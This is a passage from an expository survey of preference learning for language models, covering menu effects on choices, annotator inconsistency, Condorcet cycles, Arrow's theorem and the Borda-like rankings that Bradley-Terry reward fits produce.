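Later work has tried to learn the context's effect from less data. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) assumes that a person's underlying preferences stay fixed while the context changes how much each feature matters. For example, a robot's distance from a stove matters more when the stove is hot, but its owner's preference for safety over efficiency stays the same. With simulated users, learning the preferences separately from the context's effect cut the number of comparisons needed to a tenth. *In-Context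 Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) has a model infer a new person's reward function from a few example comparisons, without retraining. According to its theoretical analysis, the choices alone are not enough to identify the reward, but adding the time each choice took can make up for this.

### The other responses on offer

Breaking a ranking of several responses into pairs assumes that the annotator would have ranked A and B the same way if C had not been shown.

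In 1959 Luce stated this assumption for choices that involve chance. Let $P(y \mid S)$ be the probability that someone picks $y$ from a set of options $S$, often called a menu. For any two menus $S$ and $S'$ that both contain $y$ and $y'$,

$$\frac{P(y \mid S)}{P(y' \mid S)} = \frac{P(y \mid S')}{P(y' \mid S')}.$$

If every probability is positive, Luce's condition holds exactly when some reward function $r$ gives $P(y \mid S) = e^{r(y)} / \sum_{z \in S} e^{r(z)}$. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Luce's condition is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, but social choice theorists use the same name for a condition on how a group's preferences are combined. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) tests RLHF against the social choice condition.

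Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that preferences over text plainly violate Luce's condition, because any response has near-copies. Suppose people guess someone's favourite pet, and "dog" and "cat" are equally popular. If "feline" is added as an option, the people who would have guessed "cat" will split evenly between the two words, leaving "dog" with 50% and "cat" and "feline" with 25% each. The odds of "dog" against "cat" rise from 1 to 2. Under Luce's condition they would stay at 1, so "dog" would lose votes merely because "cat" had gained a synonym.

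A reward model that assumes the condition can then learn the wrong ranking. Suppose 60% of people want a candid review and 40% want a gentle one, and they choose from two equally candid reviews and one gentle one. Each candid review gets 30% of the choices and the gentle one gets 40%. The best-fitting rewards rank the gentle review above each candid one by $\ln(4/3)$, or about 0.29, although most people prefer either candid review to the gentle one. With only one review of each kind, the candid one has the higher reward, by about 0.41.

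Xu and colleagues reproduced this with a real reward model and simulated annotators. The prompt was a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, 70% of whom preferred informative answers and 30% short ones. When each menu had one answer of each kind, the reward model almost always scored the informative answers higher. When each menu had one short answer and three informative ones, the reward model tended to score the short ones higher, and its accuracy fell below 50%.

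They acknowledge that the flaw is "not pronounced" when rewards are fitted to pairs, as is usual, and suggest that developers could convert choices from larger menus into pairs. Whether that helps depends on what the annotators recorded. If they only picked a winner from the menu of three reviews, 100 choices give the gentle review 40 wins and 30 losses against each candid one, so the error remains. If they ranked all three, everyone who wants candour puts both candid reviews above the gentle one, so each candid review beats it 60 to 40.

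Comparing responses in pairs does not fully prevent this problem either. Some training methods treat a response's probability under the policy as its reward. If 60% of people prefer one message to another, these methods make each phrasing of the popular message 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the other. With 10 ways to phrase the popular message and 100 ways to phrase the other, the policy would give the popular one only 13% of the time.

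Each individual in these examples keeps the same preferences when the menu changes. The dog lovers always want "dog", and the effect comes entirely from pooling them with cat lovers. So hidden context can violate Luce's condition, but only within limits. If every choice comes from some fixed ranking, adding an option can take votes from the existing options but never give them any, because no option moves up a ranking when another is added.

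### When an added option helps a rival

Psychologists have also reported violations of that limit. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto had students choose between products such as cars, beers and restaurants that differed on two dimensions. They then added a decoy that was worse than one option on both dimensions, but worse than the other on at most one. The option that beat the decoy on both dimensions became more popular, a result known as the *attraction effect*.

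The decoy may work by changing how the options rank on each attribute, an explanation that *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) develops formally. In a simple version, an annotator counts how many places one response ranks ahead of another on each attribute, and gives slightly more weight to clarity. Response A is more accurate and response B is clearer, so she prefers B. Adding a decoy that ranks between them on accuracy and last on clarity puts A two places ahead of B on accuracy, while B stays one place ahead on clarity, so she now prefers A.

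The *compromise effect*, which Itamar Simonson described in 1989, is people's tendency to favour options in the middle. In an experiment that he and Tversky published in 1992, people split evenly between a camera at \$170 and a better one at \$240. When the menu also had one at \$470, 57% chose the \$240 camera and 22% the cheapest. The odds of choosing the \$240 camera over the \$170 one rose from even to about 2.6 to 1.

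The attraction effect has been harder to replicate than its fame suggests. Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, found 11 reliable effects in 91 attempts. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argue that the effect may be restricted to products described entirely by numbers, such as a toaster oven with a durability of 7.2. They report that it typically disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photo of a hotel room. Simonson replied in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* that the effect requires people to notice that one option is better than the decoy, and that it often appears in well-designed studies, particularly where price is an attribute.

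Annotators read prose, which lacks numerical attributes such as a durability score, so Frederick's results give some reason to expect a weak attraction effect in their choices. Recent tests on language models also suggest that the effect is weak. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) added options to the menus of a commercial model that picks among labels. A near-copy of an existing option changed the model's top choice on 15% of items, compared with 5–6% for other additions. Adding an option similar to the wrong answer lowered the wrong answer's probability, whereas the attraction effect would have raised it.

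*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found the same tendency in four language-model judges choosing among three answers. The added answer usually took most of its votes from the answer it resembled. The effect was smaller within single prompts, where only two judges still showed it. Differences between prompts therefore probably explain part of the effect, much as the mixture of dog lovers and cat lovers explains the votes for "feline".

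### Reasonable menu-dependence and the redescription reply

A person can have good reasons to let the menu affect her choice. In 1993 Sen gave the example of a guest who would like an apple but politely leaves the last one in the bowl, though she would take one if there were two. Sen also imagined someone who accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. He would learn something about the acquaintance from the extra option.

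Annotators can also learn from the other answers they are shown. Suppose one answer gives a medicine's dose as 200 mg and another as 400 mg, and the annotator trusts the first. If she is then shown a third answer that quotes the official leaflet, which says 400 mg, she will prefer the second answer to the first. This change is rational because the third answer gave her evidence about the correct dose.

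As in the dispute over money pumps, a defender of reward functions can reply that these people are choosing between different things in the two cases, since taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two. If we describe each option together with its menu, as "$y$ chosen from $S$", the guest's choices never conflict, and a reward function $r(y,S)$ represents them.

A reward function that takes the menu as an input can represent any pattern of choices. Three responses form three menus of two and one menu of three, so there are $2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 = 24$ possible patterns. Only 6 of them are consistent with a single ordering of the responses. But if the reward can depend on the menu, it can represent all 24, because we can give the chosen response in each menu a 1 and the rest a 0. Assuming that such a function exists therefore doesn't help us predict choices in one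 menu from choices in another. The function is also no use for training, since a policy returns one response to a user who never sees a menu.

A more modest redescription avoids this. The guest cares whether anyone else will get an apple, and a reward function can include that as a feature of the outcome. The same feature applies to every menu, so the redescription makes predictions that could turn out false. The annotator's preference depends on the leaflet, which developers could show her for every comparison. The reply is good when someone can say which fact about the menu matters and why. Broome sets much the same condition on relabelling outcomes.

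### The wording of the question

An annotator's answer may also depend on how developers ask for it. Ghafouri and colleagues review decades of evidence that people often construct preferences when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that people can choose one of two options yet give the other a higher number when they rate each separately. A single reward function can match the choice or the ratings, but not both.

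Formally, the wording is one more hidden context, and developers could add it to the reward model's input. But they would still have to decide which wording to use when they train the policy. When an answer depends on whether the user is a doctor, a fact about the user determines which reward applies, but no such fact determines whether the annotator should have chosen between answers or rated them.

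Ghafouri and colleagues measured the problem in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people give ratings out of 100. They used an automatic similarity measure to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM 20% of the pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms 36% were. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harmfulness, and a reworded version of it at 0.

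The overall figure for PluriHarms overstates the problem, because the prompts in four of its seven pairs differ in meaning, and a careful person should rate those differently. For the three pairs whose prompts mean the same thing, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30.

Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. More consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency does not average out. The filtered verdicts are not necessarily better, because someone who rates nearly everything 100 will look consistent whatever she thinks, so the filter may favour severe annotators over careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Their evidence also concerns ratings, and a person whose ratings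 drift could still make consistent pairwise choices.

Pairwise choices may be fragile in their own way. In experiments on "choice blindness", a researcher secretly swaps a person's answer for a different one and asks the person to explain the new answer. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) adapts this method to annotators and model judges. It reports that in earlier studies of moral and political attitudes, people noticed only 33–50% of the swaps at the time, and some then defended the opposite of what they had chosen.

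Developers could also use this flexibility by getting annotators to answer in the way the reward model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a simple game in which a vehicle makes deliveries on a grid. They taught people the game's scoring rules, which are its reward function, and then asked which of two short stretches of driving was better. Someone might judge by the points collected along the way or by how close the driving came to the best possible decisions, and the two criteria can favor different stretches.

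Showing the relevant number beside each path moved people's answers clearly towards the standard the researchers had picked, with about 40 people in each group. Training people to work out the number themselves also did this, with 10 people in each group. The training carried over to a new game for people taught to judge by points, but not for those taught to judge by quality of decisions, perhaps because calculating that quality was tiring.

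Rewording the question was the easiest method and had the weakest effect. Answers to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" followed points slightly more closely than answers to "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no statistically significant effect, though with nine people per group, only a large effect would have been easy to detect.

These results show that people with the same reward function can give different answers when questions are presented differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they change how people express a reward function, not the function itself. They could be confident of this in their game because they had taught everyone the scoring rules beforehand. They also found that answers closer to the assumed standard usually, but not always, produced a better learned reward. Annotators of short-story reviews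 have no scoring rules. If they had no settled view about candour and kindness before being trained, the training would give them the preference that developers then record as theirs.

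## Why a population may have no reward function when every member has one

The difficulties so far have arisen within one annotator, who left pairs unranked, changed her mind or pictured different users. Even if every annotator has a complete and stable ordering induced by a linear reward function, so that Claim 1 holds for everyone, Claim 2 can still fail. One reward function may not be able to represent them all, because majority preferences need not form an ordering. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in a 1785 study of voting.

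### Three consistent annotators

Suppose there are three responses to the same question. Response *a* is the bare answer, *b* adds a joke, and *c* adds an example instead. The first feature marks the joke and the second marks the example, so the feature vectors are (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). Three annotators weight these features differently.

| Annotator | Weights (joke, example) | Reward for *a* | Reward for *b* | Reward for *c* | Ranking |
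|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only the answer | (−1, −2) | 0 | −1 | −2 | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| Enjoys both, especially jokes | (2, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | *b*, *c*, *a* |
| Wants examples but no jokes | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 | 1 | *c*, *a*, *b* |

Two of the three prefer *a* to *b*, two prefer *b* to *c*, and two prefer *c* to *a*. A circle of majority preferences like this is a *Condorcet cycle*. No reward function can match it, for the same reason that none can match a cycle in one person's preferences.

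No Bradley-Terry reward function fits the population's log-odds either. If we pick an annotator at random, the odds are 2 to 1 that she prefers *a* to *b*, and the same holds for *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*. The three log-odds add up to $3\log 2$, or about 2.08. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each log-odds is the difference between two rewards, so the log-odds around any cycle must add up to zero.

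A developer who knew all three reward functions could average them into a valid reward function. But the weights here average to (0,0), so all three responses would tie, and the averaged reward would match none of the majority preferences.

Noise doesn't remove the cycle either. If the annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the rewards in the table, the two who favour *a* over *b* each pick *a* 73% of the time, and the one who favours *b* picks *a* 12% of the time. The average is 52.7%, as it is for the other two pairs. Shrinking all the rewards by the same factor brings this average closer to 50%, but it always stays above 50%. This is because halving a reward gap cuts the preferred option's margin above 50% by less than half, so two annotators with a gap of $t$ always outweigh one with an opposing gap of $2t$.

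The three groups need not be the same size. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) point out that these three rankings produce a cycle whenever each group makes up less than half of the population. Suppose 45% of annotators rank the responses *a*, *b*, *c*, another 45% rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, and only 10% rank them *c*, *a*, *b*. Then 55% prefer *a* to *b*, 90% prefer *b* to *c*, and 55% prefer *c* to *a*, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

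### One feature prevents cycles, but two do not

If every annotator had a linear reward on a single feature, majority preferences could not form a cycle. Each annotator would rank the responses by that feature, in either ascending or descending order. The larger group would win every pairwise vote, so majority preferences would follow its ranking.

Majority preferences can also avoid cycles when annotators' rankings vary much more than linear rewards on one feature allow. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black considered voters who each have an ideal point on a line, such as a preferred length, and like options less the further they lie from that point on either side. With an odd number of such voters, majority preferences form an ordering, with the median voter's favourite first.

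When annotators can rank responses in any order, their majority preferences can form any pattern. David McGarvey proved in 1953 that, whichever response is chosen to win each pair, some set of annotators with strict rankings has exactly those majority preferences. Two annotators are enough to make *x* beat *y*. One ranks *x* first, *y* second and the rest in any order. The other ranks the rest first, in the reverse of that order, followed by *x* and then *y*. Both prefer *x* to *y*, but they disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. Adding two such annotators for each pair of responses produces all the chosen majority preferences.

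McGarvey's theorem requires a population that can contain whatever rankings the construction calls for. The reward class can be much more limited, since two features are enough if no two differences between responses are parallel. Some weights $\theta$ then make *x* and *y* tie and leave no other pair tied. Suppose one annotator has the weights $\theta + \varepsilon(\mathbf{x}_x - \mathbf{x}_y)$ and another has $-\theta + \varepsilon(\mathbf{x}_x - \mathbf{x}_y)$, where $\varepsilon$ is positive and very small. Both slightly prefer *x* to *y*, and they disagree about every other pair, just as McGarvey's two annotators do.

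So restricting annotators to a small reward class does much less to ensure that the population has a reward function than the number of available rankings suggests. With two features and ten responses, each annotator has only 90 possible rankings. Yet populations of such annotators can produce all $2^{45}$ (about 35 trillion) patterns of majority preference, and only about one in ten million of those patterns is an ordering.

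If two pairs of responses differ in the same direction in feature space, an annotator with a linear reward must rank both pairs the same way. In the earlier example with short and long responses, every such annotator wants the joke in both lengths or in neither, so the majority must too.

Developers can't create this protection by choosing fewer features, because it comes from what annotators value. If a reward model used only the joke feature, it would have to give *a* and *c* the same reward, but two-thirds of the annotators would still prefer *c*.

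### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one way to combine rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every other way has a serious drawback too. Consider a rule that takes an ordering from each member of a finite group and returns one collective ordering. If there are at least three responses, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any orderings the members might have.
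- If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, so does the collective ordering (unanimity).
- The collective ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how each member ranks those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No member is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* cites a version of Arrow's theorem that replaces unanimity with "non-imposition", which requires only that no collective ranking be fixed in advance. That version must also exclude any rule that always reverses one member's ranking, because such a rule would satisfy the other conditions.

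The first condition, richness, fails when linear rewards on one feature induce everyone's ordering, and majority voting among an odd number of annotators then meets the other three. With two features, Arrow's conclusion holds again as long as no three responses lie on a line. Annotators can then rank any three responses in all six ways, so the theorem applies to each set of three and gives it a dictator. Two sets that share a pair must have the same dictator, since two people can't both always get their way on that pair. A single annotator therefore decides the ranking of all the responses.

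Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must work for every possible population, so it doesn't show that a given group of annotators has a cycle. Dai and Fleisig also warn against the naive reading that it makes direct public input to decisions untenable, and say that which of Arrow's conditions are desirable depends on the decision. Reward learning gives up his independence condition, because the fitted rewards of two responses can depend on which other responses annotators compared them with. An election usually has a fixed list of candidates, but developers sample from an endless supply of possible responses, so their choice of sample can affect the result.

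### How likely a cycle is

A theorem in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* appears to make cycles almost inevitable. It asks little of a reward function, only that it give the higher number to whichever response most annotators prefer. With no tied votes, such a function exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. For $n$ responses and any fixed number of annotators from three upwards, the paper proves that

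$$P(\text{Condorcet cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. So a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of *responses* grows. Dong and colleagues describe the result as one about a growing pool of annotators, but the pool can stay at three.

In the simplest version, each annotator independently draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Three annotators form a cycle on three responses if they hold the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, or the reverses of these, which happens in 12 of 216 cases, or 1 in 18. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate groups of three, which form cycles independently, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least about 44%. With 300 responses, it is at least about 99.7%. The theorem guarantees that a cycle exists somewhere, but on average only 1 in 18 of all groups of three form one.

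Adding annotators while keeping three responses raises the chance of a cycle to only about 8.8%, even with completely random rankings.

A second version of the theorem allows some responses to be better than others. Each response has a positive weight $\lambda_i$, and an annotator builds her ranking from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight among those left. All weights must lie between two fixed positive limits. In this model, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response $i$ to response $j$ is

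$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with reward $\log \lambda_i$. The population from which the annotators come therefore has a reward function that fits its pooled preference exactly. Cycles appear only because a few annotators are an imperfect sample of that population. If the set of responses is fixed and their weights differ, adding annotators makes cycles vanish.

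The paper's theorem supports the claim that a small panel judging many responses will almost certainly contradict any reward function on at least one comparison. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that reward models will fail to capture human preferences with high probability. The case of the annotators who disagree about jokes and examples is different, because adding annotators makes the cycle clearer if the population contains equal numbers of each type.

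The assumption about weights also limits how strongly annotators can agree. When many responses have weights between the same two limits, some must be nearly equal in quality, and these are the most likely to form cycles. A reward function that misranks them may do little harm. If the weights are far apart, cycles become rare. For three responses with weights of 100, 10 and 1, annotators prefer the better of two adjacent responses 91% of the time, and a panel of three produces a cycle about once in 14,000 cases instead of once in 18.

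Enough agreement among annotators rules out cycles in the majority preference. Suppose each annotator has a ranking and, for every pair, more than two-thirds prefer the same option. If more than two-thirds prefer *a* to *b* and more than two-thirds prefer *b* to *c*, then more than one-third hold both preferences and so prefer *a* to *c*. Fewer than two-thirds can then prefer *c* to *a*, so the majority must prefer *a* to *c*. Longer cycles are also impossible, because when no pair is tied, any longer cycle includes three options that form a cycle among themselves.

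Ouyang and colleagues reported that two of their InstructGPT annotators agreed about 73% of the time. If every comparison were equally contested, that rate would correspond to majorities of about 84%, well above the two-thirds threshold. Real disagreement is uneven, though, so cycles could still form on contested questions without much effect on the average agreement rate. Halpern and colleagues note that reward learning has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree, but that in many other settings people from different backgrounds and cultures disagree about what behaviour is correct.

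There is little data on how often annotators' comparisons of language-model responses contain Condorcet cycles. Finding a cycle among three responses requires majority preferences on all three pairs, and datasets often have only one or two comparisons per prompt. Pásztor and colleagues give the example of a dataset that contains only comparisons of *a* with *b* and *b* with *c*. Its majorities are consistent with an ordinary ranking, even if comparing *a* with *c* would complete a cycle.

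*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* reports that about 6% of randomly generated mixtures of the six rankings of three responses are cyclic, but nothing suggests that real populations are random mixtures, so simulations can't replace data from real people. Elections provide some of that data. In a 2014 review of 37 studies, Adrian van Deemen counted cycles in 25 of 265 elections, or 9.4%. This may overstate the rate, since researchers are more likely to write about an election that has a cycle. The rate also may not apply to paraphrases of an answer, because an election has a short list of candidates whom voters have reasons to disagree about.

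### What richer features do to the fit

A reward model can only respond to disagreements that its features let it see. Dong and colleagues use this to split its error into two parts. Let $\bar p$ be the pooled preference for a pair of responses. Let $\tilde p_\phi$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs that look the same to the reward model through its features $\phi$. The *excess loss* is the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss minus the loss of a predictor that knows $\bar p$ exactly. It satisfies

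$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p_\phi \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap. The embedding loss measures what the features hide. The agreement cost measures how far the reward's predictions are from the preferences that remain visible. The split is exact because the reward model makes the same prediction for all pairs that look alike to it, so only the average preference within each such group affects the second term.

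We can compute both parts for the responses with the joke and the example. In the table, we assume that the majorities are two-thirds, pairs are drawn at random, and the reward is the best available one, which here gives all three responses the same score.

| Features the model sees | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Joke only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
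| Joke and example | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

When the joke is the model's only input feature, it cannot distinguish *a* from *c*. Two-thirds of annotators prefer *a* to *b*, but only one-third prefer *c* to *b*, so the average is an even split, which hides the cycle. With the second feature, the model can distinguish *a* from *c*, and the preferences form a cycle that no reward can fit.

In general, the embedding loss can't rise when new features only split existing groups of look-alike responses into smaller ones, because averages over smaller groups are at least as close to the true preferences. The agreement cost can rise, because each split adds comparisons that the reward has to fit.

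Dong and colleagues then prove a lower bound. For a reward on $d$ features and any positive margin $\delta$ below one half,

$$\text{excess loss} \;\ge\; 2e_d + \tfrac12\,\bar P_d^{\,\delta}\,\ell_\delta^{\,2}, \qquad \text{where } \ell_\delta = \log\frac{1+2\delta}{1-2\delta}.$$

Here $e_d$ is the average squared difference between $\bar p$ and $\tilde p_\phi$. The term $\bar P_d^{\,\delta}$ is the weighted probability that three randomly drawn responses form a visible cycle in which every majority is at least $\tfrac12+\delta$. Cycles that contain a lopsided majority get less weight. The factor $\ell_\delta$ is the log-odds of a majority of $\tfrac12+\delta$. The excess loss is at least a penalty for hidden differences plus a penalty for visible cycles.

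As features become richer, the first penalty can't rise. Dong and colleagues show that a lower bound on the cycle probability can't fall, although the probability itself might fall. They infer that an intermediate number of features can be best.

The inference needs care because adding features never raises the lowest achievable loss if they only add distinctions and the score head can ignore them. Every reward that was available before is still available. In the example, the excess loss is 0.038 regardless of the number of features, while the lower bound falls from 0.037 with no features to 0.012 with both. The richer features moved error from one term to the other without making the fit worse.

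The theorem also covers only rewards whose predictions are no further from 50% than the visible preferences. Dong and colleagues call this condition mild, but the best-fitting reward can violate it. For the annotator who chose at rates of 60%, 60% and 55%, that reward predicted about 60% for the pair she split 55 to 45. Excluding such rewards can make richer features look harmful when they aren't.

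Dong and colleagues tested the trade-off on synthetic data and three real datasets. The synthetic annotators shared part of a ranking and differed in a component designed to create cycles. The real datasets were Jester, which contains people's ratings of jokes, Sushi, which contains rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench, which contains human judgements of chatbots' replies. The researchers turned the Jester ratings into comparisons, and used standard text encoders to produce features for all three real datasets.

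In all four, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of features grew, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number. For the explicit reward models, the researchers used gradient descent to fit one score to each group of look-alike responses. Dividing the groups cannot worsen a fully optimised fit, so any rise in the total probably reflects incomplete optimisation. For DPO, they kept the policy fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within each group. These averages were not the best rewards available for each set of features, so the total could rise.

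A rising agreement cost also does not show that the real datasets contain Condorcet cycles. The cost is positive whenever log-odds are not additive, which can happen even when majority choices form an ordering. Rich features can still hurt when there are too few comparisons to fit them. More data would reduce this overfitting, but it would not remove a cycle that exists in the population.

Training the features and the reward together may not find the best balance. Dong and colleagues studied a process that repeatedly fits both and then shifts the policy towards responses with higher rewards. They proved that neither the squared error from hidden differences nor the probability of cycles is guaranteed to fall from one round to the next. In a synthetic test, the total excess loss rose over ten rounds. The process can stop only when every response the policy still produces has the same reward.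 This result depends on shifting the policy from its latest version each round. The standard pipeline penalises drift from a fixed starting policy, so it can settle while responses still have different rewards.

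## What training produces when no reward fits the comparisons

When the comparisons contain a Condorcet cycle, the Bradley-Terry loss still has a minimum, so developers get a score for every response and the policy learns to favour the responses with the highest scores. Which responses score highest depends on how the loss weights errors on different pairs.

### Why the best fit ranks responses by Borda score

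Take a single prompt and an unrestricted reward class, so that each response can have any score. Suppose developers have unlimited comparisons and draw both responses in each comparison independently from the same distribution. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$.

Raising the reward of $y$ makes the model predict more wins for $y$. This lowers the loss as long as $y$ wins more often than the model predicts, and raises it once $y$ wins less often. At the minimum, the predicted and actual win rates must be equal:

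$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big],$$

where $z$ is a randomly drawn alternative. The right-hand side is the *Borda score* of $y$, the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to a random alternative. The best fit can therefore be wrong about every pair, but it gets each response's average win rate right.

The ranking follows from this. Let $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_z[\sigma(t - r(z))]$ be the win rate the model predicts for a response with reward $t$. This function is the same for every response and always increases with $t$, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's work in the 1920s and list several later rediscoveries. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for RLHF.

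Suppose 60% of annotators prefer *a* to *b*, 80% prefer *b* to *c*, and 70% prefer *c* to *a*. The Borda scores, excluding comparisons of a response with itself, are 0.45 for *a* and *c* and 0.6 for *b*. So *a* and *c* get the same reward, and *b* gets a higher one. Since *b* must win 60% of the time on average, its lead $t$ satisfies $\sigma(t) = 0.6$, which gives $t = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.405.

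| Pair | Share who prefer the first | Share the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| *b* over *c* | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| *c* over *a* | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The fit is off by 0.2 on every pair and ranks *b* above *a*, although most annotators prefer *a*. Training the policy on this fit with $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of *b* against *a* by about 58.

The fit can also contradict a majority when there is no cycle. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the responses *a*, *b*, *c* and 40% rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. The majority preferences form the ordering *a*, *b*, *c*. But *b* has a Borda score of 0.7 and *a* has 0.6, because every annotator prefers *b* to *c*. The best fit puts *b* about 0.31 above *a* and predicts that 58% of annotators prefer *b* to *a*, when 40% do. The unrestricted fit therefore fails *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the learned reward to induce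 the majority ordering whenever one exists and the reward class can induce it.

Whether this is a fault is debatable. Everyone ranks *b* first or second, while 40% of annotators rank *a* last. Halpern and colleagues say Borda favours broadly acceptable responses, and they report the standard criticism that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones that people either love or hate. How much annotators lose by this depends on how strong their preferences are, which their rankings don't show.

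The unrestricted fit does satisfy unanimity, as long as developers sample comparisons in this even way. If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, anyone who prefers *y* to some third response also prefers *x* to that response. So *x* does at least as well as *y* against every other response and also beats *y*, which gives *x* a higher Borda score.

### How the choice of comparisons affects the result

Developers rarely collect equal numbers of comparisons for every pair. In the symmetric cycle, where two-thirds of annotators prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, training on equal numbers of each comparison gives *a*, *b* and *c* equal rewards. If the data lacks comparisons of *a* with *c*, as in the dataset that Pásztor and colleagues describe, the model can fit the other two pairs exactly, with a reward gap of $\ln 2$ in each. The gap between *a* and *c* is then $2\ln 2 = \ln 4$, so the model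 predicts that 80% of annotators prefer *a* to *c*, when in fact one-third do.

If the developers had left out the comparison of *a* with *b* instead, *b* would have ranked first, and if they had left out *b* with *c*, *c* would have ranked first. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap of $\ln 4$ multiplies the odds of *a* against *c* by about a million, so which comparison happens to be missing from the sample can determine which response the policy produces.

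Uneven sampling can make an unrestricted reward violate unanimity. Suppose 80% of annotators rank four responses C, A, B, D; 10% rank them A, B, D, C; and 10% rank them D, C, A, B. Everyone prefers A to B, but the developers compare only A with C, C with D, and B with D. Since 90% prefer C to A, 80% prefer C to D, and 90% prefer B to D, the fitted rewards are about 1.39 for C, −0.81 for A, 2.20 for B and 0 for D. B's reward is about 3 points higher than A's, so the model predicts that about 95% of annotators prefer B to A. This happens because A was compared only with C, which most annotators rank first, while B was compared only with D, which most rank last.

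Even when all pairs are compared, a Borda score depends on which alternatives the developers draw. In the example with shares of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, *b* comes first when the three responses are equally common. If 60% of the sample consists of paraphrases of *a*, with the rest split evenly, *c* comes first. If 80% consists of paraphrases of *b*, then *a* comes first. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of paraphrases reflects how developers sample and filter responses as much as what people want. Procaccia and colleagues showed that reweighting the loss can reduce the effect of near-copies.

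### Replacing votes with majority labels

Before fitting the reward, some developers replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems do this, treating the minority's votes as noise. In the formula for the Borda score, every $P(y \succ z)$ then becomes 1 or 0, so the score measures how many alternatives a response beats by majority. The *Copeland rule* ranks responses by this number.

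For the annotators who split 60 to 40 between two rankings, majority labels put *a* first, because it beats both *b* and *c*. In the cycle with shares of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, each response wins one comparison and loses one, so all three get the same reward and *b* no longer has the highest.

According to Nasipuri and colleagues, *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) implements the Copeland rule by weighting the Bradley-Terry loss with majority indicators, and the resulting method satisfies both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. The method needs several annotators for each pair, and it treats a majority of 51% the same as a unanimous vote. When the majority labels form an ordering, the loss has no minimum at finite rewards, so the gaps between rewards keep growing as training continues. The guarantees also assume an unrestricted reward class.

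### How a restricted reward can contradict everyone

When the reward class is restricted, the fitted reward can violate both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency, even if developers have every annotator's complete ranking. Ge and colleagues proved this for the case where the annotators' rewards and the learned reward are all linear in the same features.

The theorem covers not only the Bradley-Terry loss but every convex loss that never decreases as a ranking error grows, and every strictly convex loss, provided that some reward gap gives a lower loss than a tie. Switching to an exponential or hinge loss, two common alternatives, therefore does not avoid the result.

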